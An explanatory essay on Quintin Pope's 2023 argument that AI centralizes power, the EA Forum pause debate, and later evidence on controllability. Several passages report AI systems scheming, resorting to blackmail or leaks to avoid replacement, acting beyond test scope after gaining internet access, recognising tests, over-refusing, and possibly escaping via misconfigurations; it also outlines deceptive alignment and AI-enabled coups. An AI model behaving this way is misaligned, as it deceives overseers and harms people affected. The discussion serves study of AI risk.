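# Quintin Pope's "AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse"

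## The 2023 debate on pausing AI and the essay's place in it

"AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse" is an essay by Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. He published it on 21 September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. That month, the forum was holding an organized debate on whether the world should pause the development of powerful AI. Pope wrote about who gains power as AI improves, and whether government regulation of AI will speed up or slow down centralization. He uses that term to mean that a few governments, companies or rich people hold a growing share of power and of the intelligence that serves it.

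The AI models in this debate are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set the weights by training: they run the model over a huge body of data and adjust the weights until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing power used to train a model and later to run it, and researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time; in 2023 the standard example was OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights to itself and sold access. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and run them, and the developer cannot take them back.

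Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. Pope relies on the broader idea of controllability, which is how reliably someone can get the behaviour they want from an AI or a person.

### From the open letter to the debate

The debate grew out of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. The institute published it on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It carries 31,810 signatures, including those of the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though other AI research could continue. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they called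 on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check.

Power was already a theme of the letter. Its signatories wrote that decisions about whether to build minds that might replace us "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, and liability for harm that AI causes. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures, goes much further by calling for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

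By September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism thought the letter was unlikely to stop anyone, but saw that it had drawn a lot of attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce risk. West invited a group of writers to debate the idea on the forum, in a format loosely based on Cato Unbound, an online magazine that publishes exchanges of essays. West hoped to clarify which policies were available, why each might help or harm, and what research was still missing, but did not expect agreement.

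Eleven people agreed to take part, all speaking for themselves, not their employers. They came from research groups such as Epoch AI, AI Impacts and Redwood Research, from campaigning and from universities, and one anonymous participant came from a major AI lab. Three essays opened the debate on 16 September, and one was planned for each day after that. The EA Forum's index of posts, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, lists Pope's essay under the sixth day. It lists nothing by two of the eleven, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and an anonymous professor. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summed up the debate on 10 October, as he had agreed to do beforehand.

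### Who Pope was

Pope was already known as an optimist about alignment when he joined the debate. Filan (2023), introducing him that June on the AI-safety podcast AXRP, described him as a leading researcher behind shard theory, an approach to alignment based on similarities between AI training and the learning a human does within one lifetime. In the same month as the debate, Pope won the $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. His winning essay argued against an analogy often used by pessimists, which treats human evolution as a precedent for AI that suddenly becomes more capable and diverges from its makers' values.

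Oregon State University's February 2024 profile, *The conscience of AI*, reports that Pope put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. Alexander's summary opens by saying that everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, which fits Pope badly. According to the profile, he worried instead about what people would do with a technology that obeys them, with results such as more effective censorship or a "values lock-in" in which social progress stops.

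### Five things people meant by a pause

The participants meant different things by a "pause". In the broadest sense, it is a voluntary or enforced halt to training AI models beyond some level. Alexander sorted the proposals into five options.

- A simple pause asks AI companies to stop for six months, or somewhat longer, and then lets them carry on. Alexander reported that the organizers could find nobody to defend it, although many participants had signed the letter that requested it.
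- A surgical pause waits until dangerous AI is close, when alignment researchers have the most useful models to study, and lasts only as long as the careful developers' lead over their rivals. A single leading lab could in theory do this alone.
- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have an agency, something like the US Food and Drug Administration, that can test new frontier models for dangerous abilities. Smaller models and routine uses would pass through quickly.
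- A total stop halts frontier development worldwide for years or decades. It appeals to people who expect that advanced AIs could deceive a regulator, or could do catastrophic damage even while under test.
- No pause leaves progress at its current rate, on the view that alignment research is going well enough or that stopping would make matters worse.

Critics throughout the debate objected that a simple pause would create a compute overhang. Chips would keep improving while training stopped, and developers could use the accumulated computing power all at once when the pause ended. Critics fear this would replace gradual progress, which leaves time to find and fix faults, with a sudden jump.

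### Pope's argument in outline

Pope did not pick one of the five. His argument runs at an angle to them, and its steps are these:

1. AIs are easier to control than people, since developers can shape what an AI perceives, how it learns and how it computes, and the AI has no rights with which to resist.
2. Large, rich organizations are best placed to build the most capable AIs, because capability rises with the scale of training and scale costs money.
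3. Free societies rest on limits to how closely anyone can control large numbers of people, and on a roughly equal spread of intelligence between rich and poor, and AI removes both.
4. AI will therefore, by default, move power towards governments, large companies and the wealthy.
5. People who judge a regulation of AI, pauses included, should therefore ask whether it strengthens or weakens that movement.

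The first two steps are claims about technology and economics. Pope expected far more resistance to the first and gave it most of his space. The third is a claim about how societies work, which he argued much more briefly. The fifth also needs the value judgement that extreme centralization is bad enough to be worth preventing. Pope supports this judgement with the claim that societies probably do not recover once they pass a certain level of centralization. Without a claim like this, a reader could accept the first four steps and still treat the distribution of power as one policy problem among many, to be dealt with after the fact.

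The essay's conclusion is a test to apply to policies. It does not settle whether to pause, though the essay is commonly misread as an argument against pausing. Pope called preventing extreme centralization "one of" the objectives for regulation and did not say how much it should weigh against other dangers. The test's result for a pause depends on the design. He thought that a uniform pause, which binds all the leading developers equally, would very likely reduce centralization, and that a pause binding only half of them would probably increase it.

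### Where the others stood

Nora Belrose of the AI research group EleutherAI made the fullest case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose expected three kinds of harm. Alignment researchers would have nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test their ideas on. Work on more capable models would move underground or to countries with looser rules. The pause would also create an overhang. If the performance per dollar of AI chips kept doubling every two and a half years, a ten-year pause would end with AI systems at least 16 times faster. Belrose was assuming that only some countries would pause. Belrose thought a global pause was unlikely and would be worse, because the world authority needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

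Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, developed that last fear. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade. Temporary bans tend to outlast their deadlines. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Training also gets cheaper over time, and Barnett suggested that human-level AI might eventually need only about 10^24 FLOP of training compute, roughly a million dollars' worth in 2023, and that a ban on something so cheap could last only under a worldwide police state. Barnett was undecided about a brief pause.

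Supporters of a pause or of strict regulation differed among themselves nearly as much as they differed from Belrose. David Manheim, of the research organization ALTER, thought that nobody could monitor or enforce an immediate temporary halt. He wanted every country to immediately pass a law banning, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy said he was not calling for a pause yet. He wanted the United States to build a regulator with licensing and emergency powers first, because otherwise everyone would return to business as usual when a pause ended. Holly Elmore, who was organizing protests at Meta's office in San Francisco, supported an indefinite global pause and argued that its advocates should take the case to the public.

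Pope's view contrasts most sharply with that of Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Bensinger wanted governments to enforce a global pause lasting decades. In his *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), he writes that, to a first approximation, it does not matter whether the most or the least responsible organization develops human-level AI first, because neither would know how to make it safe. If he is right, Pope's question about who ends up with power hardly matters, because no human would hold it for long.

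The anonymous researcher from a major lab took a position between the camps and proposed a conditional pause. Developers would keep going until standard tests showed that a model had reached a set level of danger, then stop until they could show that the risk would not materialize. One possible trigger was a model that could do 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own, with 80% reliability. The researcher argued that such a pause would come when safety researchers had better models to work with, and that far more people would accept it because no one would have to give up anything they were already doing.

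### Why so few answered Pope

Alexander described Pope as "skew" to most of the other participants, as the map above shows. Manheim believed after the debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little was about values. In his view, people who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, while people who expected it to go badly were mostly willing to consider evidence that particular systems were safe. Pope expected alignment to go well, so he worried about what the owners of obedient AI systems would do. Belrose shared his expectation about alignment, but no other participant clearly shared his test for judging policies.

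Belrose referred readers to Pope's essay, along with Barnett's, for more on the danger of tyranny under a global pause. The reference fits Barnett's essay better, because Barnett, like Belrose, feared the power of whoever enforces a ban. Pope worried mainly about the power of whoever owns the AI, and he did not discuss a world government. He did warn about national regulators with wide discretion over how people may use AI, which is probably the link Belrose had in mind.

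Alexander also complained that most participants had posted a manifesto and left, barely engaging with one another. The exception was the discussion under Belrose's essay, which drew 167 comments, compared with 16 under Pope's. The only other debater to respond directly to Pope was the anonymous researcher, whose post ended with short notes on the earlier ones. The researcher agreed that developers have real advantages in controlling AIs, but objected that Pope had not addressed the prospect of AIs much more intelligent than people. The researcher also could not tell what extreme centralization would look like or whether Pope was recommending against pauses.

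Most of the comments under the essay discuss whether an AI could escape its makers' control, and few discuss the distribution of power. One reader asked how far Pope's dislike of centralization went, and whether he would want everything released openly, which would give terrorist groups and dictatorships access too. Pope answered that he was not arguing for maximum decentralization. He wrote that present-day societies are near the decentralized end of the range that AI makes possible, and that he feared they could move a long way towards the other end quite quickly.

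## Whether AI is easier to control than people

In 2023, Pope thought that AIs might already be about as controllable as people and would soon be far more controllable. The rest of his essay depends on this, since an owner gains little power from an AI that disobeys. Late that year, he and Nora Belrose restated the case in "AI is easy to control", which put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%. Most of the detailed criticism is of that second essay.

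### Three means of control

Pope sorted the ways of controlling anyone, human or machine, into three groups: prompting, training and direct intervention in cognition.

Prompting means shaping what someone perceives in order to influence what they do. Among people, it includes offers of trade, threats, arguments and emotional appeals. It works better on an AI because the developer decides everything the AI perceives. The developer can also test many prompts without the AI knowing, and can often use the model's internals to find the most effective one. Lying to an AI or threatening it has no consequences, so developers can use tactics that would be risky with an employee.

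Training means influencing what someone does later by intervening in how they learn. Parents, schools and state propagandists try to do this, but they control only a small part of what a person experiences and cannot choose what the brain finds rewarding. An AI's developer chooses all of its training data, sets the reward for each action, and can test the trained AI in millions of situations.

Direct intervention in cognition means changing someone's thinking while it happens. People rarely do this to each other, and their methods are crude. Pope's example is getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable. Drugs and devices act on the brain imprecisely, and the law protects the brain, so an employer may not put electrodes in a worker's reward centres to make the worker more devoted. AI researchers routinely do the equivalent to models, because they can read and change the numbers inside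 a model as it runs, and the model has no rights.

This list of tools is hard to dispute. The anonymous researcher accepted it, and so did the alignment researcher Sam Marks, in a comment under Byrnes's (2023) reply to the second essay, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. The argument is weaker where it moves from having the tools to getting the result. Byrnes pointed out that anyone who trains a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can inspect and adjust every weight but might still need decades to explain satisfactorily why it produced one word rather than another.

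Training has a similar gap. A developer sets the reward exactly, but that does not determine what the model learns from it. Marks imagined human raters who press a thumbs-up button when they like an answer. During training, "the human was happy" and "someone pressed the button" are always true together. A model could learn either one as its goal, and its scores would be the same.

### Why research on AI should move faster

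Pope expected the difference in controllability to grow, because AIs make better research subjects than people. Researchers can restore a model to its original state after each experiment, so one experiment never interferes with the next. Models are also cheaper to study than human volunteers and can't take legal action against researchers. Finally, research on controlling AI looks virtuous, while people who study how to control humans have to present their work as something else, such as marketing strategy or political consulting.

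Pope's best reason is that AIs can be copied. If it cost $50 million to make one person perfectly controllable, no employer would pay, because the money would buy only one obedient worker. If the same sum made one AI perfectly controllable, the developer could make a million copies, bringing the cost to $50 each. Research that would be far too expensive for people is therefore worth the money for AIs. Pope did not mention that copying also multiplies mistakes. If the process leaves a fault in the model, all million copies have it, whereas a million employees seldom go wrong in the same way at the same time.

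Byrnes doubted that researchers will always be able to reset the AIs they test. Today's language models keep the same weights while they work, but Byrnes expects the most powerful future AIs to be more like brains, which learn all the time. If so, a test result would be open to question once the AI had read something new. Belrose replied under Byrnes's post that researchers can include this learning in their experiments by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. Researchers could then still use the method, but the results would be less conclusive, since no experiment can include everything the AI will later read.

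### Five objections and Pope's answers

Pope went on to answer five arguments that AIs will be hard to control. His answers are of uneven strength.

**Jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it not to do. Pope argued that jailbreaks don't show that AI is uncontrollable. In his view, developers and users both apply control techniques, and the model usually follows whichever came last. He compared the model to a ping-pong ball, which reverses direction because players hit it and not because of an inner tendency. Marks was unconvinced, arguing that if a developer wants a model never to produce racist text, and users can get some with a little effort, the developer has failed at alignment even though the users have succeeded.

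The distinction matters more to Pope's argument than he acknowledged. AI moves power to its owners only if they control it more than others do, and a model that obeys whoever spoke last spreads control among many people. Owners have since strengthened their control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on their pre-release tests, states that the company had found no jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1. Part of the protection comes from classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges and some harmless ones.

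A model might be **deceptively aligned**, meaning that it behaves well in training only because it has worked out that good scores will serve some other goal. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that training may favour such models. An enormous number of goals would give a model a reason to score well, and it may be simpler for a network to have any one of them and work out the right behaviour as it goes than to have the goal its developers intended.

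Pope replied that training favours short circuits. A neural network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, and a circuit is a set of connections, running through some of those layers, that does a particular job. In a network of 100 layers, a circuit that needs all 100 fits in only one way, while a circuit that needs 50 consecutive layers can begin at any layer from 1 to 51, so it fits in 51 ways. In general, a circuit of *d* consecutive layers fits into a network of *L* layers in *L* − *d* + 1 ways. More settings of the weights therefore contain the shallower circuit, and training is more likely to arrive at one of them. Pope did not spell out how this applies to deception. A deceptive model must consult its real goal, recognize that it is in training and conclude that it should play along. A model that just does the task needs none of these steps, so its circuit can be shorter.

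This is a fairly weak reason to think deception is less likely. Marks did not think anyone understood the biases of training well enough to draw strong conclusions from them. The argument also covers only reasoning within one pass through the layers. Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each written step gets a fresh pass, so a long line of thought no longer needs a deep circuit. Marks was more worried that a model could become deceptive without starting from a hidden goal. If raters reward whatever looks good to them, training will reward a model for fooling them once it is able to.

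Pope's prize-winning essay attacked an analogy between evolution and AI training, which starts from the fact that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants but produced a species that uses contraception. He said this outcome had causes specific to evolution, and referred readers to his earlier writing for the details. Marks largely agreed. Training adjusts a model's weights directly, which probably makes it harder for the model to keep habits of thought that don't help it earn reward. Pope's answer is good, but it only removes one reason for pessimism.

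Dan Hendrycks, another AI-safety researcher, argued that natural selection will favour AIs that gather resources and copy themselves, and that these will spread until they consume what humans need to survive. Pope thought this greatly overrated evolution, and compared predicting AI from evolutionary pressures to predicting an aircraft carrier's course from the breeze. Natural selection works by making many slightly different copies, keeping the best and repeating. Developers train models by gradient descent, which calculates how to change each weight to improve the result and is far more powerful per step. They can also inspect the training data and trace harmful behaviour back to the examples that contributed to it.

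That argument addresses blind selection, but people may also develop AI in dangerous directions on purpose. Byrnes expected some people to build AIs that single-mindedly pursue a goal, because they badly want to win a war, make money or impress investors. He thought a catastrophic AI takeover would be likely even if somebody found an easy technical method of control, since not everyone would use it.

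People have had thousands of years of practice at controlling other people, and they share human values to begin with. Pope mostly accepted this, but thought that GPT-4 had become roughly as easy to control. Employers still got more from a remote human worker, but he attributed this to GPT-4's lesser ability. He noted that GPT-4's answers to moral questions resembled people's, and that it worked for OpenAI nearly all the time without pay. The unpaid work shows that GPT-4 had no way to refuse the arrangement, which is different from doing each job as its owner wished. Pope conceded in a footnote that GPT-4 sometimes refused employers' instructions because OpenAI had trained it too zealously to avoid harm.

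### AIs more intelligent than people

The anonymous researcher thought Pope's most obvious omission was that he didn't discuss AIs much more intelligent than people. The researcher also thought it was still unclear whether AI would be easier or harder to control than people.

A commenter whom another reader addressed as Max argued that the models of 2023 could not have escaped from their developers even with a lot of help, so their good behaviour was evidence of weakness and little evidence of alignment. Max expected the trend towards better behaviour to reverse once some AI became able to reverse it. Max added that AIs run on ordinary software with ordinary faults, and that a simple misconfiguration is often all a human hacker needs. Finally, Max argued that whatever makes an AI easy for its developers to modify also makes it easy for the AI to modify itself. A capable AI could edit out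 an unwanted desire, such as a craving for junk food, that a person would have no good way to remove.

Pope replied that Max was finding flaws in a prison, while humans are not in prison at all. A person can change religion without telling anyone, and no overseer will restore an earlier version of their brain. He agreed that AIs will be better than people at controlling themselves and one another, and saw this as another force for centralization. The two disagreed more fundamentally about where an AI's aims come from. Pope thought these aims come almost entirely from the training data, so developers who do not want an AI to be inclined to escape should not train it on data that gives it that inclination. He cited Bing Chat, Microsoft's often badly behaved chatbot, as proof that models at GPT-4's level do not hide their faults for strategic reasons.

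The prison reply shows that AIs are under tighter restrictions than people. Max doubted whether those restrictions would hold against a much more capable prisoner. The example of Bing Chat can't settle this, because a model too weak to hide its faults would look the same as one with no inclination to hide them. Another reader suggested that a superhuman AI might need 10,000 top-end chips, so an escaped copy would have almost nowhere to run, and proposed keeping such hardware in a few known places. Max agreed that this would make escape a lot harder, but noted that human intelligence runs on about 10 watts. The proposal also conflicts with Pope's opposition to centralization, since it would make AI safer by concentrating the machines that run it.

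Pope told Max that even simple methods would most likely work on superhuman AIs. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who had written the opposite that same year. They wrote that such methods depend on human supervision, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise AIs much smarter than themselves.

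The second essay offers a way around this, in which each generation of controllable AIs helps control the next, up to very high levels of ability. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who also commented under Byrnes's post, thought the argument works if each generation can ensure that the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense, but may fail if developers can only contain each generation with monitoring and other safeguards. In that case, every AI smarter than humans might be deceptive, and might turn on people once its work became too hard for them to check. Greenblatt put the risk of catastrophe at around 15% even for AIs with exactly human abilities, because companies will want to run huge numbers of them at high speed. Marks guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope. He did not find a risk below 1% credible without a concrete plan for the handover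 from one generation to the next, which neither essay has.

Byrnes also wanted Belrose and Pope to commit in advance to disowning their essay if the most powerful AIs turned out to be unlike language models. Belrose refused, saying the arguments hold wherever developers can calculate how to change an AI's weights. That claim has not yet been tested, because the leading models of 2026 are still language models.

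### The record since 2023

Pope ended his case for controllability by saying that each of OpenAI's assistant models up to GPT-4 had been more robustly aligned than the one before, and that he saw no strong reason to expect this trend to reverse suddenly. He still held his general view in February 2024, when Oregon State University quoted him on his work with others "who also do not think we are doomed from AI".

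MIRI's list of failures shows that progress has not been steady. It cites Apollo Research tests that found more scheming in more capable models, and experiments in which models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The case most relevant to Pope's argument is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because its very rich owner could not make it behave as he wanted. In 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from well-founded claims that were politically incorrect, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. Musk said he had tried and failed to fix it by changing its instructions, and that the problem lay deeper in the model.

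MIRI selected these cases to make a point, and some come from artificial set-ups. The list also doesn't compare AI with people, who lie and cut corners too, and Pope's argument about power depends on that comparison. The owner of a million AI workers can tolerate some that cheat, as employers do now. A system that could do irreversible damage has to meet a much higher standard, so these failures are stronger evidence against the 1% estimate than against the claim that AI supplies its owners with obedient labour.

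Anthropic has published the fullest record for one company's models, and its own risk rating has worsened. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. In three of these incidents, Claude models gained access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. The model Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations in nine of those 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment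 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the usual cyber safeguards in all these cases.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If so, the models went too far in doing a job that people had given them, whereas Max predicted AIs that escape for purposes of their own. Max's warning about ordinary misconfigurations holds up better, because developers have complete control over an AI's environment only as long as they set it up correctly.

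Results also vary from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every test of resistance to hidden instructions planted by outsiders. But in coding and computer-use tests run without the extra safeguards that customers get, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

Good results are also becoming harder to interpret, because newer models recognize tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objected that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's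 behavior. Pope counted developers' ability to experiment on an AI without its knowledge as an advantage, but that advantage shrinks as models get better at recognizing tests.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the Mythos 5.2 results and tentatively agreed that the risk remained low (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's earlier August assessment for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They had little independent evidence because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues partly from experience with earlier models, as Pope did, but lists as a limitation that models' abilities and propensities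 might change suddenly with scale.

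## Whether AI concentrates power by default

An obedient AI gives its owner an advantage only over people who have nothing as good. Pope therefore also had to claim that the best AIs will belong to people who are already rich and powerful.

### What money buys

Pope listed three ways developers can scale up an AI to make it more capable: make the model bigger, train it for longer on more data, or let it use more compute while it works. Each costs money, so having a lot of money is one of the best ways to build a very powerful AI. His example was OpenAI, which started as a pure nonprofit and became a "capped profit" company to raise enough investment to stay at the cutting edge. He expected a handful of large organizations to keep leading AI development.

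The political half of the argument starts from the fact that people differ much less in intelligence than in wealth. Pope called this an "artificial" allocation of "universal basic intelligence". A billionaire can hire clever people, but cannot buy a mind thousands of times better than a bus driver's. Employees can also resign, leak documents or go on strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Anyone who wants to run a large company or a country therefore needs many people to cooperate, and has to offer them something in return.

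Pope expected that governments, corporations and wealthy individuals would eventually be able to turn money directly into "extremely loyal intelligence". They could then do without most of the people they now rely on, and so without those people's consent. Societies could become more centralized than any in history. Pope thought such societies would probably never recover but did not explain why. The most likely reason is that strikes, mass resignations and mutinies work only while the people at the top need the people below them.

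Pope's argument is vague about how quickly the need for human labour would disappear. AIs that do office work still depend on people who build power stations, repair chip factories and drive lorries, and those people can stop working. An owner would need capable robots as well as capable software to do without human labour, and Pope did not discuss robots.

Later writers have worked out parts of this mechanism in more detail. The "intelligence curse" is the idea that states and companies that get their income from AI will lose their reason to invest in people, much as some oil-rich governments neglect their citizens. This requires no manipulation or coercion. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined a more sudden version, in which a few leaders use loyal AIs to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. The career-advice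 organization 80,000 Hours now profiles extreme power concentration as one of the problems it suggests people work on.

Pope's conclusion depends on unequal access to AI, not on controllability alone. If everyone could afford equally good, equally obedient AI, it would spread power. A tenant would have legal help as good as the landlord's, and a village newspaper could investigate a ministry using AI as good as the ministry's own. Pope admitted that some forces work against unequal access.

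### Why access might stay broad

Pope got the idea for the most important of these forces from the economics blogger Noah Smith, who pointed out that running a model costs far less than training it. If a company spends $1 billion on training and has 100 million users, training costs $10 per user, and each user then pays only a little more for each task. A skill that used to belong to a few experts becomes available to almost anyone, and powerful organizations gain less from employing the experts. Pope thought this would be one of the most significant limits on centralization. *AI Closes the Gaps* (2023), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, describes an essay Smith published that month about how AI might reduce some of the biggest inequalities among American workers.

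Smith's point is good but has two limits. The first comes from Pope's own list of ways to scale. If a model does better when it uses more compute, a user who pays more gets better answers from the same model, so the best results may stay expensive. The second is that people with equal access to a skill can still buy different amounts of it. If an AI lawyer costs $10 an hour, a landlord can hire a thousand of them in a dispute with a tenant who can hire only one.

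Pope also considered the idea that small, specialized models spread among many users would beat large central ones. He thought this was partly right, but expected such models to become ordinary software, which he believed had centralized power slightly more than it had dispersed it. The technical part of this forecast looks reasonable. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight models, forecasts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, which will bring more investment in efficient models for particular fields.

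Computing has become less centralized once before. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI-safety researcher, describes the huge computers that companies such as IBM made in the 1960s, which many people on the left considered part of the military-industrial complex. Hobbyists who wanted small, cheap machines then helped to start the personal computer revolution. The researcher notes that AI is moving the other way, into ever larger data centres, and worries that concentration of power could be the "default path". This is very close to Pope's view, but the researcher stresses that people and legislators can still choose a different path.

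### Manipulating one person and monitoring millions

Pope gave two illustrations of what a large gap in access would allow. In free countries, the worst case he imagined was an attack on one person's learning:

1. The attacker builds a model that imitates how the target learns and how the target's values change over time.
2. The attacker tries many sequences of inputs on the model until one of them changes its beliefs in the desired way.
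3. The attacker arranges for the target to live through the corresponding events.

Pope doubted that any language model of 2023 could stand in for the human target, but he thought this was because nobody had designed one to imitate human learning. He believed a suitable model would not need to be more capable than GPT-4. As evidence, he pointed out that the most effective attacks on ChatGPT are also developed on much weaker models and then transferred to it. He conceded in a footnote that the comparison is loose, because those attacks exploit a model that stays the same, while a person keeps learning.

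Researchers have since built imitations of real people, with mixed results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The imitations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In a 2025 study of "digital twins" by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2 across 19 experiments, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both studies tested only whether a model can predict what someone thinks now. The attack Pope discusses requires predicting how someone's mind will change after a long series of experiences, which is considerably harder.

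His other example is simpler and much closer to reality. In an unfree country, the government could have AIs read everyone's messages and decide whom to imprison. Pope called this "CommisarGPT". He thought that even a model weaker than GPT-4 could probably do the reading, and that the main obstacles were engineering problems such as collecting and processing so many messages. The system could also use smartphones to monitor much of what people say aloud.

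In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring social media. According to its operators, the tool sent reports on protests in the West to the Chinese authorities. In March, TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a language model that would flag content sensitive to the Chinese government, such as complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. These cases show that people are building early versions of such tools, but not that any system reads most of a country's messages or decides who goes to prison.

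This example also complicates Smith's argument. Pope thought mass monitoring was feasible because AIs are cheap to run, but the same low cost lets ordinary people share in AIs' skills. OpenAI's investigators also believed that the monitoring tool ran on a version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Models released to everyone are also available to governments that want to watch their citizens.

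### Who builds the best models

Concentration can mean that a few organizations develop the best models, that a few provide them to everyone else, or that a few decide what the AIs do. These don't always occur together. For example, a handful of companies might develop all the leading models but sell them to billions of people who use them as they please.

Spending on AI infrastructure supports Pope's claim that AI is centralizing by default. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, five American companies plan to spend as much as $828 billion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion. The total approaches the US defence budget of roughly $1 trillion.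 Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reported that the total for the four largest spenders was nearly three times its level two years earlier. Their commitments for later years are even larger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reported that Alphabet alone accounts for more than $1 trillion of the $3 trillion-plus total, which also covers Oracle.

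Hardly anyone else could afford this, but the spending may not bring these companies lasting power. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported that all five companies except Microsoft spent more on infrastructure and other capital investments in the third quarter than their operations brought in. If they have built too much, they may have to sell computing power cheaply to everyone else.

The hardware is also very unevenly distributed between countries. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images of Horinger's cooling equipment to calculate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate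 that about 113,000 of its AI chips were running there. Those chips would be equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI hardware, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest that month was a Google site, with about the capacity Horinger is estimated to have. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites have each been the largest since then, so no single company dominates.

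The Chinese gap is weaker evidence for Pope than it looks, because it comes partly from American policy. Cottier and Bye blamed US export controls for Huawei's slower and less efficient chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia and thought the controls would make it unlikely to catch up. Pope's claim was about what happens by default, and a gap that a government deliberately widens is evidence more of state power than of economies of scale.

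Open-weight developers have stayed close to closed ones even though many of them have much smaller budgets, which suggests that money and chips are not all that matters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

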